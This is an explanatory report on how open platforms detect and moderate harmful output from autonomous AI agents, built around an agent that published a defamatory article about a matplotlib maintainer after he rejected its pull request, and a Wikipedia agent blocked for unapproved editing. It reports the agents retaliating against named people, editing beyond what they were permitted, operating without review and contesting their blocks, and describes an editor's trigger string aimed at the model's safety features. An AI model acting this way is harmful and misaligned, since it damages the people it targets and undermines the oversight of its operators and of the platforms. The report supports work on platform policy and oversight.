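# How open platforms can detect and stop harmful output from autonomous AI agents

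## How an AI agent came to publish an attack on a software maintainer

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a comment or changing a file, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it accounts and instructions. Since the start of 2026, operators have used agents on open platforms, which are sites where nearly anyone can open an account and publish without prior review, such as code-hosting sites, social networks and wikis. An agent on such a site can write and publish something harmful about a named person before any person reads it.

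In February 2026, an AI agent appears to have offered a change to a widely used piece of software, had it turned down by a volunteer, and within hours published an article attacking him by name. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists the case as *Incident 1373*. The entry identifies neither the operator nor the model. Most of the evidence comes from three parties with a stake in the story: the volunteer, who wrote four long posts about it; the agent, which blogged about its work as it went; and the operator, who came forward anonymously.

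### The rejected pull request

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, is a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. A maintainer, who is often unpaid, runs a software project and reviews other people's contributions. Users download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The project keeps its code on GitHub, a site where outsiders propose changes by opening pull requests, which the maintainers accept or reject.

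Reviewing pull requests takes time, and coding tools had made them easy to produce. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four posts under that title, describes a surge of low-quality contributions that had led matplotlib to require that a human be responsible for any new code and able to show that they understood the change. At first, people were pasting in chatbot output. Agents working alone began contributing only in the weeks before the incident, and their numbers grew after the release of OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and Moltbook, a social network for them.

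On 10 February an agent known as MJ Rathbun opened pull request 31132 on matplotlib from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The task, taken from the project's list of open issues, was to replace the array function np.column_stack with a faster equivalent. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a script first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The project's automated build failed almost at once because the replacement cannot join a one-dimensional array to a two-dimensional one as the original does. A second attempt changed nine uses in four files and passed.

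Shambaugh closed the request with a comment that the issue was for human contributors. The issue carried the label "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh explained in his second post that he had found the speed-up himself and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn by making the fix. The account was easy to recognise as an agent's. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed to the row of crustacean emoji on its profile, a reference to OpenClaw. The maintainers later judged the performance gain too fragile and dependent on the machine to be worth the effort, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

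### From the rejection to the article

The agent recorded what it did next in a log. It used GitHub's command-line tool, which sends typed commands to the platform's API, the interface that programs use to read from and post to the site. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands. One fetched Shambaugh's public profile, another searched matplotlib for the issues and pull requests he had written, and a third retrieved the closed pull request with its comments.

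The agent used the results to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. He had at least seven performance improvements of his own in the project, including a 25% speed-up, yet he had rejected a change that cut the running time of an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh said the agent also searched the wider web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

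The article ran to about 1,100 words under the title *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. It relied mostly on claims about Shambaugh's motives rather than on the code, attributing the rejection to prejudice and insecurity and portraying him as a man guarding a "little fiefdom" against a rival that could do his work. The agent published the article by saving the text in its own repository (a project's store of files) and pushing it to GitHub Pages, which turns such files into a public website. It then commented on the closed pull request, tagging Shambaugh, with a link and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder." The first link was faulty, so the agent deleted that comment and posted another. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons, and the agent's plans for the following days included watching for Shambaugh's reply and documenting further incidents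 to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

Other matplotlib developers replied in the thread. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and to read the project's policy on generative AI. Shambaugh wrote a long reply that offered the agent "grace" and said that publicly accusing someone of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to having a pull request closed.

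An apology titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* appeared on the agent's site on Wednesday 11 February. The text, which survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki, admits that the response was "personal and unfair", accepts that maintainers set limits for good reasons such as the burden of review, and promises to read a project's policies before contributing. The agent kept sending pull requests to other projects.

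### How the operator had set the agent up

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published parts of the operator's statement in his fourth post. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests with little guidance.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is software that connects a model to tools, memory and schedules. A language model only produces text, so the framework runs the commands in that text and returns the results to the model for the next step. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a few plain text files define much of an OpenClaw agent's character. The framework copies those files into the prompt each time the agent wakes, which happens when a message arrives, when a scheduled task is due, and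 about every 30 minutes regardless.

The operator relied heavily on the schedules. The operator told the agent to create recurring tasks to check for mentions, find projects, copy their code, open pull requests and respond to issues, and the agent then managed those tasks itself. GitHub's tool could act for the account because it held an access token, a revocable credential that lets a program use an account without a person logging in each time. The agent also kept a blog at the operator's request, built with the publishing program Quarto, and the operator read it to follow the work.

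The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it. The operator switched among language models from several providers, so no single provider saw all of the agent's activity.

The operator said their supervision amounted to "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reception of its attack on Shambaugh, the operator told it to "act more professional", which may have prompted the apology. The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the article beforehand. However, between those two denials the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, from the context, seems to be a mistake for "did not".

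One earlier blog entry supports the claim that nobody checked posts before they went up. *Today's Topic* (Rathbun, 2026), published two days before the attack, is a template with its blanks unfilled, including the placeholder for the day's main finding. An operator who reviewed entries would be unlikely to let it through. The entry is evidence that posts habitually went unreviewed, but it doesn't establish whether anyone read the article about Shambaugh before it was published.

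The operator also released the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md and which is written in ordinary English. The opening lines describe the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God". The file also has instructions to hold strong opinions, call things out, support free speech, and, under the heading "Don't stand down", push back against any human or AI that tries to intimidate the agent. The limits are brief: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." A closing line invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is.

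Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually use a jailbreak, elaborate wording meant to get past its safety training, and the file contains none. The set-up also would not have needed an order to attack. A scheduled check could have given the model the rejection in a prompt that also told it not to stand down. The agent had a blog to publish on, and its operator preferred not to be asked.

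### How far the agent acted alone

Nobody has established whether this is what happened. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives 20% odds that the operator ordered the article or expected it and approved, and 5% odds that a human was posing as an agent.

Shambaugh's case that the agent acted autonomously rests partly on timing. In his third post, he charted the account's GitHub activity using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The pull request, the article and the apology all fall within that period, with the article coming eight hours in. The research and the successive posts of roughly 1,000 words also followed each other too fast for a person working by hand,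 and they contained plain factual errors of the sort that models invent. The blog's prose had the familiar marks of machine writing, whereas the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The operator's post also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's used straight ones.

Shambaugh lists other evidence about the operator's role. The operator denied directing the attack, and the agent had commented on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident. The personality file would account for the behaviour, and the operator and the agent published matching copies of it, except that the agent's lacked the last few lines. Nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. Shambaugh also argues that a troll would probably not have apologised and then left everyone else alone, and that an attentive operator would have taken the article down once the apology was up.

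Within the 75%, he considers two explanations. In the first, the operator wrote a combative personality file and then neglected to monitor the agent. Errors such as "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" sound human, and the file includes an instruction to notify the user of any change, so an operator should have known about edits. In the second, the agent gradually became combative by editing the file itself. OpenClaw's default file encourages such edits, many of the lines read as if a model wrote them, and the operator could not tell when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on, absorbing other agents' posts. Shambaugh thinks a mixture is most likely, with some lines from the operator and some from the agent.

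In support of the 20% case, Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous and unverifiable, apologised half-heartedly, and could have made up both the statement and the file. The public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub. The operator could message it throughout the 59 hours, and later showed that they could post to the blog. Interest in OpenClaw was high enough that pretending to have an autonomous agent might have been worthwhile. An hour or two after the story took off, someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This created a profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists were behind it.

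The 5% case has the least evidence. In its favor, no attack of this type had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. Shambaugh adds that it is unclear whether these people typed the posts themselves or prompted their agents to write them.

The evidence is much better at ruling out the human impostor than at distinguishing between the other two possibilities. A person at a keyboard is unlikely to have kept up regular activity for 59 hours, but an operator could have sent the agent one short instruction in the eighth hour. Willison said at the time that the episode looked to him like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it. On the operator's role, Shambaugh has to rely on what the operator and the agent said. He had himself warned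 against giving much weight to the agent's comment about guidance, since in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself. The gap between his 75% and 20% estimates is therefore less certain than it looks. Slashdot (2026) reported that the operator deleted the virtual machine, so the records that might have resolved the question are probably gone.

Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator intended the attack matters less than people suppose, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. For a platform, this is largely right, since GitHub would have received the same commands from the same account in both cases. The operator's intent does affect which remedies would work. Requiring the operator to approve each post could have stopped an article nobody had read, but not one the operator wanted published.

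### Five points at which someone could have stopped the article

A person or a program could have intervened at five points between the closing of the pull request and the article reaching its readers. Different information about what was happening was available at each point.

At every step, the agent sent a prompt to a model provider, and each prompt included the agent's personality file. A provider could in principle have seen the instruction not to stand down, the search results about Shambaugh, and the article as the model wrote it. But the operator rotated providers, so each one could have seen only the steps it handled. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when a user asks through their websites, but if that is true, it did not help here. Some operators also run openly available models on their own computers, so no provider sees the prompts or the output.

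**The agent framework.** OpenClaw had the most complete access to the agent's activity. The personality file, the agent's memory, the operator's messages and each command before it ran all passed through it. It could have paused before running the command that published the article and asked a person to approve it. But the framework ran on the operator's machine, under the operator's settings, and the operator had told the agent not to ask. Shambaugh stresses that no central body can shut such agents down, because the software is free and is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

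At the account and API layer, GitHub could see the account, its access token and the order of its requests: a closed pull request, a lookup of the person who closed it, a search through his past work, new files on the agent's website, and a comment tagging him. It could also see that the account stayed active through the night, but it could not see the personality file or the operator's messages. Each request on its own is something developers do every day, and GitHub's terms permit automated accounts as long as a person takes responsibility for them.

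This layer can stop an agent quite easily, as MJ Rathbun found later that day. In *Afternoon Ops*, Rathbun (2026) reports that an attempt to join GitLab, another code-hosting site, had stalled at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) and an email check. GitHub's command-line tool had also lost its login on the agent's machine, so the agent could not open pull requests until someone restored the login. These obstacles were unrelated to the article and limited what the agent could do regardless of what it was about to write.

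The agent's text appeared on two pages, which different people controlled. The matplotlib maintainers could moderate the pull request thread, where they could read the agent's comment and see the link and the person it named, but they had no control over the agent's website. GitHub hosted both, so it could examine the finished article, though it could not have told from the text whether a human had approved it. Accounts differ on what happened to the article. The Register found the post gone, with the saved version in the repository still accessible, and could not tell whether the agent, the operator or GitHub had removed it. Shambaugh says the post stayed up after the apology, and takes this as a sign that nobody was in charge.

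Forums, search engines, news sites and chatbots receive a text only after it is published, with a link and perhaps readers' reactions. The story spread fast, and Longterm Wiki lists two discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that reached about 911 and 2,105 points. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article and readers had not read the full thread or his own account.

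The technology news site Ars Technica then ran a report on the incident with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that they came from an AI tool and retracted the report. Anyone could have read the rejection and the agent's reply in the pull request thread, which was public the whole time.

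## Why existing moderation misses agents

GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh and the comment that linked to it, even though it already banned personal attacks. The failure therefore has more to do with what prompts moderators to look at a post, and how little of an agent they can see when they do, than with missing rules.

### What GitHub's terms allow

GitHub's terms of service, in the version of 27 April 2026, state that "You must be a human to create an Account." They allow agents to use machine accounts, which exist only to perform automated tasks. The person who sets up a machine account must accept the terms on its behalf, give a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account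 in addition to a free personal one.

The owner is also responsible for everything posted under the account and for any harm that results. But GitHub requires little that would help anyone enforce this. Free account holders do not have to give a real name. The account clauses do not require a label showing that a program runs the account, or require the owner to read what it posts. Other platforms require even less. Shambaugh points out that joining Moltbook took only an unverified X account.

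In an email to The Register about the matplotlib case, a GitHub spokesperson pointed to the terms and the owner's responsibility. The Register noted that GitHub does not specify whether an owner must keep a working public email address, answer enquiries or take part in a complaint process. Its reporters had written to the Gmail address on the agent's account and received no reply. Their report of GitHub's response does not mention whether the agent's article broke any rule.

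The article probably broke GitHub's rules. GitHub's harassment policy bans "targeted personal attacks", and its acceptable use policies ban defamatory content and the abuse of individuals. Neither makes an exception for software. The harassment policy does allow criticism of public figures, projects and topics of public interest, and a defender of the article could argue that this covers matplotlib and the public debate over its treatment of AI contributors. However, the article was mostly about one volunteer's supposed insecurity, which is hard to fit under that allowance.

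Staff also had the power to act. They may remove content that violates the law or GitHub's policies, and they may suspend any account "with or without cause, with or without notice". These clauses give permission and impose no duty. A user in a dispute with another user releases GitHub from all claims arising from it, and the summary above that clause puts it more bluntly: "we will not be involved". (GitHub's summaries are not legally binding.)

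Staff have only crude tools for using their moderation powers. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) explains that staff cannot edit or hide individual files, so they act on a whole repository or account. Suspending an account blocks the user from logging in but leaves the content visible, so suspension alone would have stopped the agent's new posts but left the article up. Flagging an account hides all its content but lets the user carry on, so flagging alone would have hidden the article but left the agent running. Staff could have acted more precisely by disabling the repository for the agent's website, which would not have removed any code. The link that Willison reproduced shows that the website had its own repository.

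GitHub's permissive terms explain little of the failure. Staff could already remove an account without cause, so a ban on machine accounts would only have given them one more reason to do so. The terms matter more afterwards, when someone wants to hold the account's owner responsible and has only an email address to identify them by.

### Moderators mostly wait for a report

GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam* explains how to report a user, issue, pull request or comment, all of which are already visible to others when someone reports them. As of 2024, according to Tucker and colleagues, GitHub automated some spam flagging but relied on human reviewers for other violations, because judging code requires context and wrongly removing it can break other people's software. Other hosts also depend on notices and manual review. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, says in its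 transparency report for the second half of 2025 that people review notices of illegal content without automated processing.

This arrangement depends on somebody noticing the post and complaining. Shambaugh noticed quickly because the agent tagged him. Otherwise, he might have learned of the article much later, perhaps from someone who had searched for his name. The person under attack also has to make the case to the platform while dealing with the attack's other effects.

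A quick response to a report could have taken the article down sooner but could not have prevented its publication. It is hard to judge whether GitHub was slow, because neither Shambaugh's first post nor The Register's story mentions anyone reporting the article to the company.

### Useful and harmful agents make the same requests

A platform that gets reports too late would also struggle to recognise a dangerous agent from its use of the API, because harmless programs make the same requests as MJ Rathbun did. A program that suggests reviewers for a change might look up who has worked on what, and a program that maintains a project's documentation saves pages to a website. The agent's requests were harmful because of the text it sent and the person the text was about.

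The volume of ordinary automation makes the problem worse. GitHub published its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the March figure and roughly 42 every second. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish article based on reporting by The Information, gives a consistent earlier count of about 4 million AI pull requests in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026.

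These figures do not mean that agents sent 110 million unsupervised contributions to strangers. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, and many of the drafts will have come from agents that a developer had started and was watching. The figures can also miss agents. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, explains that GitHub compared pull requests that showed signs of an agent with those in which it detected none, so an undeclared agent that left no signs would be counted as human.

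The share was lower in a narrower sample of open-source software. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents named as co-authors on 10% of pull requests across a million important repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025.

Most pull requests started by agents seem to be welcome where they arrive. @IT reports that users merged 90% of them within two weeks in September, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. In February, the agents' rate was 83%, slightly below the rest. Open-source maintainers describe something very different. Julien Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* cites an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, who works on the AI framework Genkit, that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. Both numbers could be right, because GitHub's figure includes people accepting the work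 of their own agents, while Portilla Edo's covers what maintainers receive from outside. Even so, a platform that blocked everything resembling an agent would mostly block work that somebody wanted.

### Maintainers control only their own project

GitHub leaves much of the daily moderation to each project's maintainers. Under GitHub's community guidelines, anyone with write access to a repository can edit, hide or delete other people's comments there. The matplotlib maintainers could therefore have deleted the agent's comment and its link, but they would have had to ask GitHub's staff to remove the article itself.

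GitHub's 2026 controls for maintainers have the same limit. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* lists caps on open pull requests, an option to restrict pull requests and issues to collaborators, and temporary limits on who can interact with a project. These controls respond to a real problem. Danjou quotes Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source programs: "the cost to create has dropped, but the cost to review has not." But he calls the option to close pull requests a kill switch, because it also shuts out useful contributors.

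None of these settings could have taken down the article, but one of them might have prevented the quarrel. If matplotlib had accepted pull requests only from collaborators, the software would have blocked the agent's request, and no volunteer would have had to close it under his own name. But the setting would also have shut out the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside.

### One article is not spam

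GitHub's rules on automation are mainly about quantity, and a program can count much of what they cover. The acceptable use policies prohibit "automated excessive bulk activity", such as spamming and automated starring, which inflates a project's popularity. GitHub's policy on disruption mentions empty pull requests, mass following and floods of notifications. Under the API terms, the company can suspend access for "excessively frequent requests".

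Software that counts suspicious activity would have found very little in the attack on Shambaugh. The attack consisted mainly of one fluent article and a comment linking to it, posted in a thread where the subject was relevant. The harassment policy applies to a single post, but to apply it, someone has to read the post, work out whom it is about and decide whether it goes beyond criticism. The defamation rule is even harder to apply, because someone has to find out which statements are false.

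Limits on API use often affect harmless agents. DonanımHaber reports that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that he frequently ran into GitHub's limits and that the system was not designed for agents. A coding agent can reach a limit through a busy day of legitimate work, while an agent that writes one defamatory article stays far below it. MJ Rathbun was also sending pull requests to other projects, so a strict limit might have caught it, but only by chance and for activity unrelated to the article.

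### Each company sees part of the agent

No single company saw all of MJ Rathbun's activity, and GitHub saw only the requests that reached its API. GitHub would have more information if the agent were Copilot, the coding assistant it sells, which can also work as an agent. GitHub's terms define Copilot's input as including prompts, attachments and conversation history, so if Copilot posted something abusive, GitHub could in principle trace the post to the instruction behind it.

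The division of information among companies helps to explain why none of them anticipated the article, but it was no obstacle to removing it. The prompts could have given some warning before the agent wrote anything, and they might have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. Without them, a moderator could still see that the finished article attacked a named volunteer.

### Why platforms do not review first

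A platform could avoid the delay by checking posts before they appear, but the most obvious objection is cost. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GitHub handled 3.35 billion pushes, or uploads of changes, in September. GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year to keep up. It would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers to spend one minute on each pull request that agents started in September.

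That is a strong argument against having people read everything, but a much weaker one against automated checks. GitHub already runs push protection, which checks for passwords and access keys that developers are about to expose by accident. It made 5.8 billion scans in the year covered by *Octoverse*, according to @IT. However, a program can find an access key by matching a simple pattern, because keys usually have a recognisable format, while detecting an attack on someone's character takes judgement that will sometimes be wrong. A platform could also check only the text that agents address to people and not their code, which would be a far smaller job.

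A general queue would also delay security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside software a project relies on, had more than 30 million pull requests merged during the year, and many of them removed known security flaws.

Wrong decisions can do more damage on a code-hosting site than on a social network. Tucker and colleagues explain that removing one widely used component can break every program that depends on it. They also describe GitHub's response in March 2024 to the discovery of a hidden back door in xz, a file-compression library. GitHub disabled the project and blocked both maintainers, then quickly unblocked one, Lasse Collin, once it was clear he had played no part. Less prominent users may wait longer for a correction. Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* describes three security and intelligence specialists whose accounts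 GitHub hid from public view without warning. One of them, Roelof Temmingh, was compiling a list of research tools when GitHub hid his account.

GitHub also objects to heavy removal on principle. Its *2022 Transparency Report* (2022) cites free expression and commits the company to limiting removals "as much as possible" within the law. When the European Union proposed in 2018 to make platforms filter uploads for copyright infringement, GitHub campaigned successfully for an exemption for open-source platforms. It argued that programmers legitimately reuse so much code that filters would constantly raise false alarms. That argument applies less well to an article about a person, which has no such reason to resemble thousands of lawful copies.

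Privacy is a weaker reason not to check content in this case than in general, because the article about Shambaugh was on a public website. GitHub treats private repositories as confidential, and its staff may enter them without the owner's consent only for listed purposes such as security, although these include automated scanning for content known to break the terms.

GitHub also has a financial reason to avoid rules that make agents look unwelcome, because it makes much of its income from subscriptions and has a growing business in agents. Its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said in an interview that 50 million of its 225 million users used Copilot every day (Bhatia, 2026, *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’*). @IT reports that use of Copilot's cloud agent, which carries out assigned tasks on its own, grew by 230% in a year. Microsoft, which owns GitHub,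 has moved GitHub's management into its AI operation. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, took the move as a sign of what GitHub is now for.

GitHub's incentive is less simple for agents that other companies or hobbyists supply. DonanımHaber notes that GitHub charges mainly per user, so an outside agent can add a great deal of traffic without adding a subscription. GitHub would save money by restricting such agents, even as it promotes its own. Tucker and colleagues note that GitHub also differs from social networks in that it doesn't depend on angry readers to sell advertising. A commercial motive plausibly explains GitHub's generally permissive attitude, but there is no direct evidence that it rejected a particular safeguard to protect sales of Copilot. Cost and the risk of wrongful removals would explain most of its reluctance even without that motive. American law also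 largely shields hosts from liability for what their users post, which removes one source of pressure to check posts before they appear.

### Whether ordinary harassment rules are enough

Some of this suggests that platforms need no special rules for agents. An invented accusation does the same damage whoever wrote it, and GitHub's policy already covers it. Under a rule that ignores authorship, moderators also don't have to establish whether a program wrote a post, which they often cannot do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, told The Register that he might not immediately spot an AI arguing with him on its own. He does not need to, because his project bans people as soon as they make personal attacks.

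A convincing standard for removal is whether an article is false and abusive, regardless of whether a human or an agent wrote it. This standard leaves harmless articles up and protects the large majority of agents, which never attack anyone.

Existing moderation works less well as prevention. A ban deters people partly because they value their account, their reputation or their standing among colleagues. An agent has no comparable stake, and its operator may be anonymous and may not be reading its posts. The operator can also easily start again with another email address, although this would break GitHub's rule against opening accounts to evade moderation. Human harassers do this too, but they have to write each new attack themselves. An operator can leave an agent to research and write attacks overnight, on as many targets as it finds, while each target still has to discover the article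 and report it, and a moderator still has to read it.

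## Setting rules for agents: bans, registration and labels

A platform that wants more than its ordinary harassment rules has four main options. It can ban agents, approve each one before admitting it, admit any that carry a label and name a responsible human, or judge posts only by their text, regardless of who wrote them.

A ban saves moderators the most work, because they can remove an account without examining each post once they know an agent runs it. But it also shuts out useful agents and gives every operator a reason to hide that they run one. Requiring approval lets the platform learn who the operator is and what the agent is for before it posts anything, although someone has to read the applications. Labels take little work, help readers decide how far to trust a post, and give people with complaints someone to contact, but they don't limit what an agent can publish. Judging only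 the output, as GitHub already does under its harassment policy, allows harmless agents to keep posting, but moderators have to assess each text, usually after publication.

### Wikipedia's approval process and its ban on generated text

The volunteers who edit the English-language Wikipedia also write its rules, and they have long required approval for automated editing. As of May 2024, the bot policy also required a bot to be harmless and useful, use its own account and have a responsible operator. The operator applies publicly for approval of a particular task, and volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial before deciding. The policy also covers scripts that help a person edit faster.

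This process suits a program with one predictable job, such as repairing dead links. An agent that chooses its own topics has no fixed task for the group to test, and good behaviour during a trial would be weak evidence of how it would respond when its work is rejected.

Wikipedia also has rules that apply to text regardless of who submits it. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), said only that people should not use large language models to generate new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a broader guideline on writing articles with large language models. The 22 March version prohibits using a model "to generate or rewrite article content", with exceptions.

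Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports a vote of 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with Maiberg's total of 42.

Editors soon narrowed one of the two exceptions. The 22 March version let people use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. By 27 March, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the wording was "basic copyedits". A person must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. The other exception covers translating articles from another language. As of June 2026, Wikipedia's information page on large language models called the rule a "near-blanket ban" and said basic copyediting means fixing spelling or splitting an overlong sentence, not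 rephrasing a passage.

According to the same page, editors could already remove bad generated text under older rules on sourcing and neutrality. The main change under the ban is that an editor who is certain, or nearly certain, that a model wrote a passage may act without finding a specific error in it, and whoever wants to keep the passage has to show that it is sound. This is a strong argument for a ban on a site where volunteers do the checking, since a model can produce an article much faster than a person can verify one. But according to a footnote, editors are very often not certain where a text came from, and in those cases they have to check it as before.

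The rules on discussion matter more for harassment than the rules on articles. According to the information page, editors should not have a model write their comments, though they may use one to check their grammar. Other editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model obviously wrote, and may seek a block if someone keeps posting them.

### The TomWikiAssist case

Wikipedia's older rules were still in force when an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling software company Covexent. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which retells interviews by the news site 404 Media, reports that Jacobs asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. After it edited several, he let it work independently and stopped following it closely. He thought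 Wikipedia lacked important information that the agent could supply, though he found some of the agent's articles quite strange.

The agent wrote mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its new articles included ones on Long Bets, a site for public wagers on the distant future, and Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, describes the Long Bets article as competent and formatted well enough to pass a casual review.

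On 6 March, the volunteers who check every new article recognised the agent's writing as a model's, and an editor called SecretSpectre left a standard warning on the account's talk page, where editors exchange messages with a user. The agent added a notice to its profile that an AI agent operated the account only after this warning. In *Being Flagged* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), it conceded that it should have done this at the start, because reviewers can make better decisions about an edit when they know what produced it.

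In the same post, the agent defended its edits. It said that SecretSpectre had responded to the style without checking the citations, and that it had confirmed those citations against databases of scholarly papers. It admitted to smaller errors, such as wrong years and misnamed fields in citations, and another editor had already found citation errors in the Constitutional AI article. None of the accounts describes a full check of the agent's work, so the quality of the edits is still unclear.

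Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The block relied on the old approval rule. The ban, which Lebleu proposed, came two weeks later, on 20 March. In a later post, the agent called the block "fair" and said it had been editing for weeks, which conflicts with the dates in other accounts.

Around the time of the block, an editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger safety features in Claude, the Anthropic model the agent ran on. The Wikipedian reports that the agent then stopped posting. Several days later, Lebleu asked on the talk page what the account had been for. Wikipedia normally lets blocked users write on their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length, naming Jacobs as its operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in the project's public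 code that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts.

The agent responded by posting a complaint on the talk page under the heading "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's civility policy because an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It called the string harassment and the questions about its operator an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from posting on Wikipedia's complaints noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

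The agent moved to other sites, as MJ Rathbun had done a month earlier. On 12 March it published *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) on a blog hosted by GitHub. The post says editors hardly mentioned the agent's edits and instead asked who ran it, whether a human was behind it, and whether Jacobs had told it to edit. It names two editors by their usernames and calls the string "a direct attempt to manipulate my responses". It leaves out the complaint the agent had filed. The agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the string.

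These posts were much milder than the article about Scott Shambaugh. *The Interrogation* criticises what people did on a public page, contains no research into their lives, and accepts that the editors had good reason to block the account and look for a human responsible for it.

Jacobs had some part in the posts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The posts are therefore poor evidence that agents retaliate without prompting. The edits look more independent, since both Jacobs and the agent said that it chose the articles under a general instruction. The agent also said that Jacobs reviewed nothing before publication.

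Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' attempts to identify him, but he accepted responsibility for any error the agent made, in an interview with Adair that Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة* summarises. He expressed some regret about the effect on editors, and Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised at "how upset some people got".

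Wikipedia's approval rule gave Lebleu clear grounds to block the agent without anyone having to prove that its articles were bad. But the rule didn't stop the agent from publishing them, because the site's software let an unapproved account create articles. Editors learned the operator's name only because the agent volunteered it. The Wikipedian points out that the disclosure raised another problem, since Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity and an agent could just as easily invent an operator.

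### What open-source projects require

Software projects have adopted their own rules, most of which allow AI but require human involvement. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories that were still active and had at least 100 recorded changes. They searched contribution guidelines, dedicated AI policy files and the files that projects write to guide coding agents, then read the matches to discard false ones. They found 245 repositories with a policy and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

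The three researchers each classified a third of the policies by hand. To test consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of 180 answers, or 90%.

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the work. Nearly half (48.8%) require disclosure of AI use, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable.

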